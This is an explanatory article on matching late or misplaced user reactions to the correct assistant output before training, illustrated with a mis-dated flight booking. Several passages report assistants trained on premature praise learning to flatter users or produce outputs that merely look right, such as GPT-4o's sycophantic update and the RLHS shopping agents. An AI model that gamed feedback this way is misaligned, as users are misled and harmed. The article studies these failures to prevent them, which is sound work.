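# Matching late user feedback to the right output when updating deployed AI assistants

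## How assistants learn from their users, and how feedback comes to miss its target

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is built around a language model, a large neural network that generates text, and many assistants also have tools for searching a database, editing a file or booking a ticket. Companies keep changing their assistants after release, guided partly by their users. When a user presses thumbs-down, rephrases a question or undoes an edit, the company gets some evidence of how well the assistant did. Much of that evidence arrives late, when the assistant may already have given other answers or the company may have replaced the model.

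An output is one thing the assistant produced, such as an answer, an edit, or an action with a tool. A reaction is anything a user says or does after an output that may indicate its quality. Some reactions are explicit feedback, which the user intends as a judgement, such as a thumbs-down or a written complaint. Others are implicit feedback, where the company infers a judgement from what the user does next, such as repeating a request.

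### The update cycle

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the others. Training changes the weights, but telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The praise or complaint can still affect the rest of that conversation, because the model processes the earlier messages before each reply. But *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that any such improvement is lost once the feedback is no longer in the text the model processes. To keep it, the company has to build it into a new version of the assistant. A version is the exact set of weights, instructions, stored skills and memory that produces the assistant's outputs.

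The company starts with a log of the assistant's conversations. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* reduces each record in the log to the user's task with its context, the assistant's response, and the user's next turn (message). From the users' reactions, the company either computes rewards, numbers that training is meant to increase, or picks out lessons, the outputs and corrections it accepts for training. A correction is a reaction in which the user says what the output should have been. The company uses the rewards or lessons to train a candidate version, tests it, and releases it if satisfied. Users then start reacting to the new version.

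Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested the cycle on a small scale with a simulated shopper and a 0.6-billion-weight model. Each day the model attempted 30 shopping tasks, and the shopper reacted to each attempt in words. A judge, which varied between experiments, decided which attempts became training data for that night. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on tasks outside its training data. When the judge had access to the true outcome of every attempt, the test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. The cycle can therefore work with correct labels, but a company that relies on its users has only their reactions to go by.

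The pace of updates varies widely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, while *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding-tool company Cursor can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Not every reaction goes straight into training. A conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) separates an outer loop, in which developers use user feedback and usage figures to find what needs work, from an inner loop, in which they train the model on tasks chosen for that purpose.

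Users rarely give clear judgements. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 82% of follow-up messages expressed no explicit feedback and 17% expressed a negative view. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found praise in only 1.25% of user messages in the same collection. This scarcity gives a company good reason to use whatever reactions it gets and to interpret them by simple rules.

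### What an update changes

A company can also update an assistant without changing the model's weights. It can rewrite the instructions that the model receives at the start of each conversation, add a note to a memory from which the assistant retrieves text, or store a skill, which is a written procedure for a kind of task. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies assistants whose weights stay fixed and which improve only through memory. After a task ends, these assistants receive either a bare signal of success, such as a customer confirming that a problem has gone away, or, if they failed, a correction that gives the full sequence of actions they should have taken.

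A stored note, such as "repeat the travel date to the customer before paying", is easy to inspect and delete, but it helps only when the assistant retrieves it at the right moment. A change to the weights needs no retrieval and can affect requests that only loosely resemble the lesson. That breadth is useful, but it also makes a bad lesson dangerous, because nobody can open the weights and delete just that lesson. Either kind of update will preserve a mistake if the company has misread the user reaction that prompted it.

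For changing the weights, three methods matter most.

In supervised fine-tuning, the company collects requests paired with outputs it wants to see more often, and trains the model to give those outputs higher probability. OpenAI uses it as an early stage, with ideal responses written by people or existing models. When a company updates a model from user reactions, it can use the outputs that users praised as examples. It usually leaves out failed outputs, because training on them in this way would make them more likely.

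A preference pair contains two outputs for the same request, one marked as better. A common way to train on pairs is direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to raise the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. For example, if the better output becomes twice as likely as it was in the frozen copy and the worse one half as likely, the ratio between them has grown fourfold. Jin and colleagues built such pairs from complaints. When a user responded to an output with feedback, a model rewrote the output to address it, and the rewrite became the preferred output in the pair. Before training, their model beat ChatGPT's original replies in 32.5% of comparisons. Afterwards it won 52.0%, against 46.3% for a model trained on rewrites that didn't use the feedback. These figures reflect the judgements of another language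 model, though a small study with human raters pointed the same way. Training on pairs also worked better than fine-tuning on the preferred outputs alone, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the lack of bad examples in fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because users judge few outputs, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users can leave on a reply, which appears on roughly 0.1% of messages. Their reward model estimates the chance of a heart for any reply, including replies that no user has seen, and they combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and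 safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight collected 28% more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Because a reward model applies what it learns from a few reactions to many outputs, errors in those reactions can affect many outputs too.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that promoting outputs that users praised and suppressing those they complained about can make a model worse. One reason they suggest is that some users praise a model for going along with a harmful request. But even sincere feedback on an ordinary request can teach the model the wrong thing.

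### A flight on the wrong day

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a return flight on 15 June. At 10:02 version A of the assistant books it for 14 June. At 10:03 the user writes "Perfect, thanks." The user then asks about luggage, and at 10:05 the assistant answers correctly. At 10:06, after opening the ticket, the user presses thumbs-down on the luggage answer and writes "wrong date". At 15:00 the company replaces version A with version B. Three days later the user cancels the flight and pays a fee.

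The booking was wrong and the luggage answer was right. All four ways that feedback can miss its target occur in this short exchange.

*The reaction has not arrived yet.* If the company trains on the day's log that night, the cancellation is still three days away, and the log does not show that a reaction is missing. The delay is the time between an output and a reaction to it, and here the strongest evidence of harm has the longest delay. Han and colleagues labeled every reply without a heart 0, which treats replies that have no heart yet the same as replies that will never get one. This probably does little damage with hearts, because users often leave them to close a conversation. Applied to cancellations, the same rule would record the booking as trouble-free for three days.

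*Feedback can be attached to the wrong output, or to the wrong part of one.* The thumbs-down at 10:06 is an error signal, a reaction or later event that counts as evidence of a wrong output. It concerns the booking, but the user pressed the button under the luggage answer, perhaps because it was the nearest. The usual way of reading logs makes the same mistake. Liu and colleagues, like much of the work in this field, treat each user turn as possible feedback on the reply immediately before it. Deciding which output, step or component an error signal concerns is called attribution. Even after the signal is matched to the booking, the faulty step must still be found, because the assistant had to interpret the request, work out the date, fill in the airline's form and write a confirmation. Penalizing the whole sequence penalizes the correct airport as well as the incorrect day.

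The words "wrong date" help identify which answer the user means, since an answer about luggage would not contain a travel date. But the user never writes "15 June", so the company would have to recover the correct date from the original request. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that users' feedback to conversational assistants often lacks the detail needed to act on it, and one participant remarked that explaining why a response is wrong is hard.

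*The user reacted before knowing the result.* The user sincerely replied "Perfect, thanks" to a confirmation message, but had not yet opened the ticket. Waiting for more reactions does not remove this one, because it arrived promptly, on the right output, and is positive. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings that a simulated customer gave before learning how the purchase had turned out. The ratings rose during training while the real value of the purchases to the customer fell, eventually below zero. Kongsilp found the same problem in a customer-service simulation where customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. In that simulation, 80% of the lessons came from failed attempts for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

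*The reaction concerns a version no longer in service.* Any training after 15:00 starts from version B, but both outputs came from version A, so the reactions to them are stale feedback. They may still be useful if B makes the same mistake with dates. If B already repeats the date to the customer before paying, the lesson may be redundant, and if B handles bookings through a different tool, the logged steps may no longer match anything it does. The cancellation also arrives while B is in service, so a company that files complaints by arrival date will count A's error against B.

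### What a naive training job would learn

A hypothetical training job runs at midnight on the day of the booking. It pairs each output with the next reaction in the log, assigns a reward of +1 for praise and −1 for a thumbs-down, and ignores version numbers.

| Output | Reaction paired with it | Reward from the naive job | Reward that fits the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking for 14 June | "Perfect, thanks." | +1 | −1 |
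| Luggage answer | Thumbs-down, "wrong date" | −1 | +1 |

Both signs are wrong, so reinforcement learning would make the mistaken booking more likely and the correct luggage answer less likely. Supervised fine-tuning would add the booking to the training set as an example to imitate and leave out the luggage answer. With preference pairs, a model asked to revise the luggage answer in light of "wrong date" might well insert a travel date that nobody requested, and training would then favour that version over the correct original.

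The average reward is zero in both columns, so a company that watched only its overall satisfaction score would see no difference between the right labels and the swapped ones. When the cancellation arrives three days later, the midnight job has already finished, and the booking keeps its +1 unless someone changes it.

One mislabelled conversation among millions would hardly change a large model. Misplaced clicks may also partly cancel out if they fall on good and bad outputs alike. Thanks given before the user has checked the result do not cancel out, because they consistently favour outputs that look right at first sight. A model can tolerate more of these errors when it has more sound training data. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, three of five small models collapsed after a first night of training that included between one and three failed attempts, which the judge had marked as approved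 because the conversations ended politely. Those models had few other examples to dilute the bad ones. A large company has far more data, yet OpenAI still had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

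## Recording reactions and deciding how long to wait for them

Some of the information the midnight job lacked in the flight example, such as what was on the user's screen at 10:03, can't be recovered later. A company therefore has to decide what to record before it knows which outputs will turn out badly.

### The feedback record

Each output needs its own identifier that later events can include. For example, an airline's cancellation notice contains a ticket number, and the company running the assistant can connect the notice to the booking only if it stored that number with the output. The record should also identify the full version of the assistant that produced the output, including any note added to its memory as recently as an hour earlier.

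The company should also record the propensity, which is the probability that the version in use would produce the output it gave. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and usually draws one at random, so the same request can produce different outputs. If version A, asked for a flight on 15 June, books the 14th with probability 0.30, the company should expect to find the same mistake in other conversations. At a probability of 0.001, the mistake would be rare. Some methods of training on old outputs also require the propensity. The company should store it immediately, because recomputing it later would mean restoring the exact version, including its memory, as it stood at 10:02.

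The record should include when the assistant produced the output, when the user reacted, and when the company received the reaction. The last two times can differ. For example, if the user cancels with the airline at 09:20 on the third day, the company may not find out until the airline sends its list of cancellations overnight. If the company later tests a training rule on its old logs, it needs the arrival time. Otherwise, the test will let the rule use a cancellation the company had not yet received.

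The last item is what the user could see when reacting. This matters because thanks from a user who has opened the ticket are stronger evidence than thanks for a confirmation message. Here is the record for the flight booking. The propensities are invented, and day 0 is the day of the booking.

| Field | "Perfect, thanks." | Thumbs-down, "wrong date" | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output identifier | booking-1 | luggage-1 | booking-1 |
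| Version | A | A | A |
| Propensity | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Time of output | Day 0, 10:02 | Day 0, 10:05 | Day 0, 10:02 |
| Time of reaction | Day 0, 10:03 | Day 0, 10:06 | Day 3, 09:20 |
| Time of arrival | Day 0, 10:03 | Day 0, 10:06 | Day 4, 02:00 |
| What the user could see | Confirmation message only | Luggage answer, and the ticket opened just before | Ticket |

The record keeps the thumbs-down under the luggage answer, where the user clicked. A separate field should hold the company's conclusion that the complaint is about the booking. The company can then revise that conclusion without losing the record of the click.

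Definitions need version labels as well. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system at the Chinese company Kuaishou that keeps its definition of a conversion (a purchase or other action the advertiser wants) under the same version as the time limits its model uses. If a company starts counting rephrased questions as complaints, its assistant's complaint rate will jump even though the assistant hasn't changed. Without a label on the definition, an analyst could easily blame the latest update for the jump.

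### Ratings on each output and ratings afterwards

The company can also influence which reactions it gets. Microsoft's design guidance recommends a feedback control, such as a pair of thumbs, a scale or a text box, on every output when users can judge the outputs one by one. The control supplies the output identifier automatically, but the guidance warns that users may not understand which output it refers to, as in the flight example. It also warns that people with moderate views may stay silent, so the company may hear mostly from users who are delighted or angry.

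A rating for the whole session comes later, when the user has seen more, but it doesn't identify the faulty output. If one of ten outputs in a conversation is wrong, a company that applies the user's one-star rating to all ten mislabels nine. The assistant could instead ask about a single output later. The day after the booking, for example, it could ask, "Is the date on your ticket right?" The answer would be linked to that output by an identifier and would come from a user who has had time to check. Such questions interrupt the user, so a company would probably reserve them for actions where a mistake would be serious.

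Questions the company asks later reach only the people still using the assistant. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured at Apple how people use a voice assistant after an unhelpful response. They sampled one interaction from each of about 14,000 smartphone users over two weeks in August 2021, and human reviewers judged about 80% of the responses helpful. Users who get unhelpful responses may differ in other ways from those who get helpful ones, so the researchers weighted the two groups to match on factors including device, type of request, earlier activity and time of day.

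After an unhelpful answer, users were slower to come back. The gap between them and the comparison group in the probability of having returned peaked at 3.2 percentage points about 24 hours after the answer. It was statistically significant from hour 8 to hour 65 and had faded after about a week. These users were also active on fewer of the following three days. The unhelpful answers were not randomly assigned, so the result depends on whether the weighting captured every relevant difference between the groups.

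An effect of this size can help compare thousands of users, but it is nearly useless for judging one output. Suppose 50% of users return within a day of a helpful answer and 46.8% return within a day of an unhelpful one. If 20% of answers are unhelpful, learning that a particular user stayed away for a day raises the chance that the answer was unhelpful from 20% to 21%.

The effect on surveys depends on how many dissatisfied users leave. Xiu and colleagues give an example in which 60% of users are satisfied and the dissatisfied are 30 points less likely to return. Out of 1,000 users, 600 satisfied and 280 dissatisfied ones would remain to answer the survey, so measured satisfaction would be 68%. The largest gap in return rates they measured after a single bad answer was 3.2 points, which would shift the result by less than one point, though repeated bad answers could shift it more.

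Users' requests also change over time. In a second sample, new users worded their requests more unusually than established users did, but the difference disappeared over six months as some adapted and others left. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on unusually worded requests as on ordinary ones. A falling complaint rate can therefore mean that users have stopped making the requests the assistant gets wrong.

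### What silence means after six hours

A user who hasn't complained about an output may be satisfied, or may have left and will never complain. If the output is recent, the user may also still complain later. Advertising companies have long faced this problem of delay, since a purchase can follow an ad by up to a month. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) adds a second model that predicts the delay, and the same reasoning works for complaints.

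Let p be the probability that an output eventually draws a complaint, and suppose the delays of those complaints follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. A complaint that has not yet arrived then has the same chance of arriving in the next hour, however long it has already taken. The mean delay is 1/λ, and the share of complaints that take longer than t is exp(−λt).

If a complaint arrives after a delay d, the output was one that draws complaints, which has probability p, and the delay was d, which has density λ·exp(−λd). The likelihood of this observation is the product:

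p·λ·exp(−λd)

If the user has been silent up to age e, there are two possibilities. Either no complaint will ever come, with probability 1 − p, or one will come but takes longer than e, with probability p·exp(−λe). The likelihood of silence is their sum:

1 − p + p·exp(−λe)

Training sets p and λ to the values that make the observed complaints and silences jointly most likely. In practice, both numbers depend on the case, so a flight booking can have a higher p and a longer mean delay than an answer about luggage.

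How much an unanswered case should count depends on its age. At age zero, the formula for silence equals 1 whatever p is, so a brand-new output gives no information about p. As the case gets older, the formula approaches 1 − p, the likelihood of a confirmed success. In between, silence is partial evidence of success. Chapelle describes the two extremes as discarding a case when it is too early to tell and treating it as a negative once the elapsed time exceeds the predicted delay.

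Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers at the same moment, and 100 of them will draw a complaint, with a mean delay of 24 hours. If the delays are exponentially distributed, 1 − exp(−6/24), or 22%, of the complaints will have arrived after 6 hours.

| Hours since the answers | Complaints received | Apparent error rate | Chance that a silent answer will still draw a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
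| 6 | 22 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| 24 | 63 | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 55 | 90 | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| 120 | 99 | 9.9% | 0.1% |

A company that treats silence as success after 6 hours will count 978 answers as successes, although 78 of them are wrong. To receive 90% of the complaints, it has to wait about 55 hours (24 times the natural logarithm of 10).

If the company only wants the overall error rate, and it knows how long complaints tend to take, it doesn't have to wait that long. It can divide the 22 complaints by the 22% that should have arrived and estimate a total of about 100. Chance variation in the number of early complaints makes this estimate noisier, with a standard error of about 21 complaints, compared with 10 after 55 hours. The estimate also doesn't identify which of the answers without complaints so far are bad.

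The weak point is the assumption about delays. After 6 hours, 22 complaints fit an error rate of 10% with a mean delay of 24 hours. But an error rate of 20% with a mean delay of 48 hours would produce 23 or 24 complaints in the same time, so a company could not tell the two apart from the early complaints alone. The shape of the delay distribution matters too. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays in advertising have long tails, often fit no standard distribution and can change over time.

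Assistants may well get both quick and slow complaints, because some users object as soon as they read an answer and others only when they act on it. Suppose 50 of the 100 complaints have a mean delay of 1 hour and the other 50 a mean delay of 47 hours, so the overall mean is still 24 hours. After 6 hours, 56 complaints have arrived, and a company that assumes a single exponential distribution will divide 56 by 22% and predict a total of 253 complaints instead of 100.

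### Learning the delays from late complaints

Estimating delays from the complaints that arrive today makes them look shorter than they are when usage is growing. Suppose 10% of answers draw a complaint, with half of the complaints arriving the same day and half the next day. The assistant gives 1,000 answers on Monday and 2,000 on Tuesday. On Tuesday the company receives 100 complaints about Tuesday's answers and 50 about Monday's, so it looks as if two thirds of complaints come on the same day. Releasing a new version distorts the estimate even more, because at first the version has only recent outputs, so all complaints about it are quick ones.

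Li and colleagues designed their system to address this problem. It uses a short window and a long one. When the short window ends, each ad click enters the training data with whatever has happened so far. The long window is the period over which the company wants to predict conversions. The short-window conversion rate equals the long-window rate times the share of conversions that arrive within the short window, just as 2.2% is 10% times 22% in the case above. A separate model learns this share from newly arrived conversions. It accounts for how many conversions the system had predicted for each earlier period, which corrects both for busy days and for days with unusually promising clicks. In the Monday and Tuesday example, the company would compare 50 complaints with the 100 it expects in total from Monday's answers, and 100 with the 200 it expects from Tuesday's. Both comparisons give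 the correct share of one half.

Late conversions train only the delay model in this system. The model that predicts whether a click will lead to a conversion learns from each click once, when the short window closes. In an A/B test, which gave some users the new system and kept the rest on the old one, revenue rose by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%. Kuaishou then moved all its traffic to the new system. The gains show that the method can cover its costs at billions of requests a day, but a company with a few hundred complaints a week would struggle to estimate a separate delay for each kind of output.

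### Provisional labels that later reactions correct

At Twitter, where the mix of ads and users shifts constantly, delaying a model update by even five minutes could hurt the model's performance, according to Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019) in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*. They therefore used no waiting window. Every ad enters the training data immediately, labelled "not clicked", and if the user clicks later, a second copy enters labelled "clicked".

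The equivalent for an assistant is to record every output as a success at first, then add a separate failure record if a complaint arrives. Once all the complaints are in, the 1,000 answers have produced 1,100 records, 100 of them failures. The raw failure rate is 9.1%, which is too low because the 100 bad answers are also counted as successes.

Ktena and colleagues correct for the double entry in two ways. The first trains the model on the raw data, then divides its predicted rate of failures by its predicted rate of successes. In this example, 9.1% divided by 90.9% gives 10%. The second changes the weight of each record during training. A failure counts as 1 and a provisional success as 1 − p, where p is the true failure rate. The 1,000 successes then count as 900, so the 100 failures make up 10% of the total. (The paper's main text multiplies both weights by 1 + p, and a supplement derives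 the simpler pair. For a single kind of answer, both pairs give the same rate.) Since p isn't known in advance, training uses the model's current estimate.

The supplement compares this method with waiting. The score is the percentage by which a model's prediction error is lower than that of a rule that always predicts the average click rate. The model scored 8.02 with a one-hour window, 11.21 with a nine-hour window, and 11.47 with provisional labels and the correction. Better labels explain most of the improvement over the one-hour window, and fresher data add a little. In a week-long live test, revenue per thousand ad requests was 55% higher with the weighted method than with uncorrected labels. The test ignored the advertisers' budgets, so the figure isn't a direct measure of earnings.

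Neither correction can add complaints that haven't arrived yet. Six hours after the 1,000 answers, the data contain 1,000 provisional successes and 22 failures, and both methods give an error rate of 2.2%. With steady traffic, late complaints about older outputs make up for the missing ones. A newly released version has no older outputs, so the estimate is too low just after release, when the company most wants to know the error rate.

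Provisional labels may do more harm when training an assistant than when training a click model. The click model predicts slightly wrong rates for a while, but an assistant that has learned to imitate provisional successes may book more flights on the wrong day before the complaints come in. It seems safer to use provisional labels for a reward model, which like a click model only makes predictions, and to keep unconfirmed outputs out of the fine-tuning examples.

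A user can also reverse a success after it is recorded. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied purchases in Alibaba's Taobao app that customers later returned for a refund. In one analysis, they counted purchases over a three-day window and refunds over a six-day window. To predict the share of clicks that lead to a kept purchase, they separately estimated the chance of a purchase and the chance that no refund follows, then multiplied the two. This method overestimated the share by 4%. A model that predicted the share directly overestimated it by 24%, although it ranked clicks almost as well.

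The flight booking has the same two stages, since the user first thanks the assistant and may later cancel. A company could estimate how often users thank the assistant for a booking and how often they cancel after thanking it, with a separate window for each. Luo and colleagues also combine a waiting window with provisional labels, which reduces the number of labels that need correcting. If the company in the worked case waits 6 hours before entering any labels, 78 of the 1,000 answers start with the wrong label instead of 100.

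### Fixed windows in coding assistants

Many systems use a fixed window. The shortest are in code completion, where an assistant suggests the next few lines while a developer types. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a modified editor plugin that reports an acceptance if the developer presses Tab, and a rejection if the developer makes another edit or does nothing for 10 seconds. Silence counts as failure here, the opposite of the rule for complaints. This is reasonable because a developer has to act to accept a suggestion. But a developer who needs 12 seconds to read a long suggestion would be recorded as rejecting it, which may teach the model to keep its suggestions short.

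RLinf's published results don't test the rule. The developers didn't have enough real users, so they used another language model to score the completions. The small model they trained rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which shows that the training works when every output gets a reward, but not whether ten seconds of user behaviour would have given as good a reward.

Acceptance is also a weak measure of code quality. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate, then found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures "accepted and retained characters", the part of a suggestion that stays in the code after the developer accepts it. GitHub reports that its newer model increased this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

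Checking whether code survives takes longer, and it isn't obvious how long to wait. A check after a few seconds misses the developer who accepts a suggestion, runs the program and then deletes the lines. A check after a week may count good code as a failure because the developer deleted it when the plan changed. Survival can also reward unwanted output. During reinforcement learning, an early version of GitHub's model learned to write longer completions with too many comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty. Comments don't break a program, so a survival check alone might never have caught the problem.

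A company can instead use its own records to choose a window for each kind of output, such as the time within which 90% of past complaints about that kind of output arrived. The window may be short for coding edits, since Cursor's feedback can arrive within an hour. For the answers in the worked case, it is 55 hours. If a company with a 55-hour window released a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, every confirmed lesson would come from a version eleven releases old.

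### Early indicators of late outcomes

When an outcome takes weeks, a company may look for earlier events that predict it, as medical researchers do when they measure cholesterol instead of waiting for heart disease. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) credits one version of this idea, the surrogate index, to 2016 work by Athey and colleagues. The index combines several early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome, which the company then uses.

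Suppose an assistant has made 1,000 flight bookings today. In past data, 50% of users who searched for the same route again within an hour of booking later cancelled. The rate was 3% for users who opened the ticket and did not search again, and 10% for users who never opened it. Today these groups account for 50, 800 and 150 bookings respectively, so the company can expect 25 + 24 + 15 = 64 cancellations. By the evening, it also knows which 50 bookings are most likely to be cancelled and should be checked first.

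The prediction stays valid only if an update affects cancellations only through the early events. Suppose a new version writes more reassuring confirmation messages but books just as many wrong dates. Fewer users will search again, so the index will improve, but cancellations will not fall. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants failed in a similar way, as their ratings rose while the value of the purchases fell. To guard against this, a company can keep comparing each version's predictions with the actual outcomes, although it must wait for those outcomes.

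Zhang and colleagues predict long-term listening from daily data rather than from any single early event. They worked on podcast recommendations at Spotify, which wants to recommend shows that people keep returning to in the 60 days after discovering them. A newly released show doesn't have 60 days of data, so their method first learns from the complete histories of older shows how listening in the first days correlates with later listening. For a new show, it starts with a broad estimate of the 60-day total and narrows it each day as data arrives. It also tracks the estimate's uncertainty, so that the system keeps trying shows that might still turn out well.

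They compared this gradual method with three others in a simulation based on real listening data for 200 shows. One tried to maximise the share of users who came back the day after discovering a show, one waited the full 60 days for each result, and one, unrealistically, saw every outcome immediately. They measured regret, the listening lost by not always recommending the best show. The method based on next-day returns kept accumulating regret throughout. The one that waited did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The gradual method did only slightly worse than the one that saw every outcome immediately.

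When new shows kept replacing old ones, waiting no longer did better than relying on next-day returns, and the gradual method had less than half the regret of either. This case is closer to an assistant whose versions change every few weeks, because the company is already using another version by the time the full results for one arrive. Spotify also ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users, then adopted the approach for its podcast recommendations. The deployed system ranked shows by the gradual estimates but did not deliberately try out uncertain ones.

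The method depends heavily on the older histories. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what it had learned from them with an uninformative starting guess, it performed about as badly as waiting the full 60 days. A company whose assistant has handled flight bookings for a year has such histories for bookings, but it has none for a tool it connected last week and will have to wait for the first outcomes before it can tell which early signs to trust.

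## Matching a reaction to the turn it concerns

The field that names the output at fault is still empty for the 10:06 thumbs-down. A company can fill it in cheaply using the order and timing of events. It can also have a language model read the comment, track the user's edits, or ask the user, but these methods cost more or take more effort.

### The output nearest the click

The simplest rule assigns a click to the output that has the button, and a typed message to the output just before it. This rule takes no extra work and is correct whenever users react to what they have just read, but here it wrongly assigns the complaint to the luggage answer.

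*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful version. The assistant stores its users' preferences, such as "show each step" for algebra, and learns which ones to give the model for each request. After each answer, a program computes a score from the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" contribute −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" contribute up to +1.

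The program also compares that message with the one that prompted the answer. It converts both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computes their similarity, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. If the similarity is below 0.2, the program reduces the score, because a user who has changed the subject may no longer be reacting to the answer.

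In the flight example, the user asked about luggage and then wrote "wrong date". If the similarity of the two messages falls below 0.2, the program attributes less of the error to the luggage answer. It still attributes none to the booking, because it only considers the answer immediately before the feedback.

Hao and colleagues tested their assistant on mathematics and programming tasks with 60 simulated users, each taking part in 60 sessions. The assistant completed 55.2% of the tasks, about the same as the 54.4% for an assistant that wrote itself a summary after every session, and it ran out of turns less often (26.4% of sessions against 28.8%). These figures reflect the whole system, so they are weak evidence about the scoring rule.

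A separate check on logs from a smaller experiment is more informative. Moving the similarity threshold to 0.1 or 0.3 made no difference to what the system learned, but adding misleading words to the negative list doubled the size of the learned adjustments and largely changed their direction. Each session centred on a task, so the simulated users had little reason to change the subject, and the threshold has not yet been tested on a conversation like the one about the flight.

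### Sharing the blame by elapsed time

A company can also divide a reaction among several recent outputs. The idea comes from work on people who train a program by watching it act. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a trainer signals approval or disapproval and the program learns to predict those signals. The program then chooses the action it predicts the trainer will like most. When the trainer gives no signal, the program learns nothing from that moment, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

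Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer reacts shortly after the behaviour. If the program acts every few seconds, it is clear which action the trainer means. If it acts several times a second, it has already taken other actions by the time the trainer presses a button. TAMER therefore divides the feedback among the recent actions according to how long people usually take to react. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this part of the method to research on response times in visual search tasks.

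Suppose an action lasts from time tₛ to tₑ and the feedback arrives at t_f. If f is the probability density of the trainer's delay, the action's weight is:

w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t_f − tₑ to t_f − tₛ

This is the probability that the delay has the right length to connect the signal to that action. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which follows Knox and Stone's instructions, uses a gamma distribution for f. With a suitable shape, its curve starts at zero, rises to an early peak and then falls slowly. An action in the last instant before the signal gets almost no credit, since nobody reacts that fast.

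*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler distribution, in which every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds is equally likely. An action that began 3 seconds before the signal and ended 2 seconds before it gets a weight of 1/3.8, or 26%. An action that filled the last second before the signal gets 0.8/3.8, or 21%, because the final 0.2 seconds don't count. With these weights and 15 minutes of human feedback, the researchers trained a program to play the Atari game Bowling better than people do.

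*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a 2021 survey, describes the best choice of distribution as "unclear and largely unexplored". Robot developers can apply the same reasoning without a distribution. If a person takes over from a robot, the robot's actions in the preceding moments were probably going wrong, so the developer can mark those moments as bad.

Conversations need a longer timescale. The thumbs-down came a minute after the luggage answer, so a four-second limit would give both outputs zero weight. A company might instead weight each output by exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the number of minutes between the output and the reaction, and scale the weights to add up to 100%.

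| Output | Minutes before the thumbs-down | exp(−Δ/2) | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage answer | 1 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Booking | 4 | 0.14 | 18% |

The booking now gets some blame, but the correct answer still gets most of it. Adjusting the two-minute constant can't fix this, because any curve that falls with time assigns more blame to the later output. A curve that peaked at four minutes would assign most of the blame to the booking here, but it would misplace complaints from users who react at once.

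The effect on training depends on how the company uses the shares. The *Prosody* implementation multiplies the reward by each output's share, which would give the booking −0.18 and the luggage answer −0.82. Warnell and colleagues leave the reward at −1 and use the share to decide how much a wrong prediction counts. With their method, the predicted reward for a type of output tends towards the average of all the rewards assigned to it, weighted by share.

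The booking gets a reward of +1 at full weight from "Perfect, thanks" and −1 at a weight of 0.18 from the thumbs-down, so its average is (1 − 0.18)/1.18, or +0.69. The luggage answer starts at −1, with a weight of 0.82, but if 20 other users praise similar answers, its average rises to (20 − 0.82)/20.82, or +0.92. More data therefore corrects the mistake about the luggage answer but not the one about the booking, because premature thanks from other users also raise the booking's average.

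Timing is more useful if the company measures it from what the user last looked at. The record shows that the user opened the ticket just before clicking, and the ticket number identifies the booking. If the user opened it 15 seconds before the thumbs-down, the same formula assigns 59% of the blame to the booking. This is still a weak basis for a label because the luggage answer was also on the screen when the user clicked.

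### Reading the comment

At most, these rules search the words "wrong date" for negative terms, whereas a language model can interpret what they mean. The company gives the model the conversation with each output numbered, the comment, the place where the user clicked and what the user had on the screen. The model has to name the output at fault and copy the faulty passage, or abstain. An ordinary program can then check that the passage appears in that output, which catches passages the model made up.

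Here is what a good matcher should return for four comments the user might have left at 10:06.

| Comment | Output | Passage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
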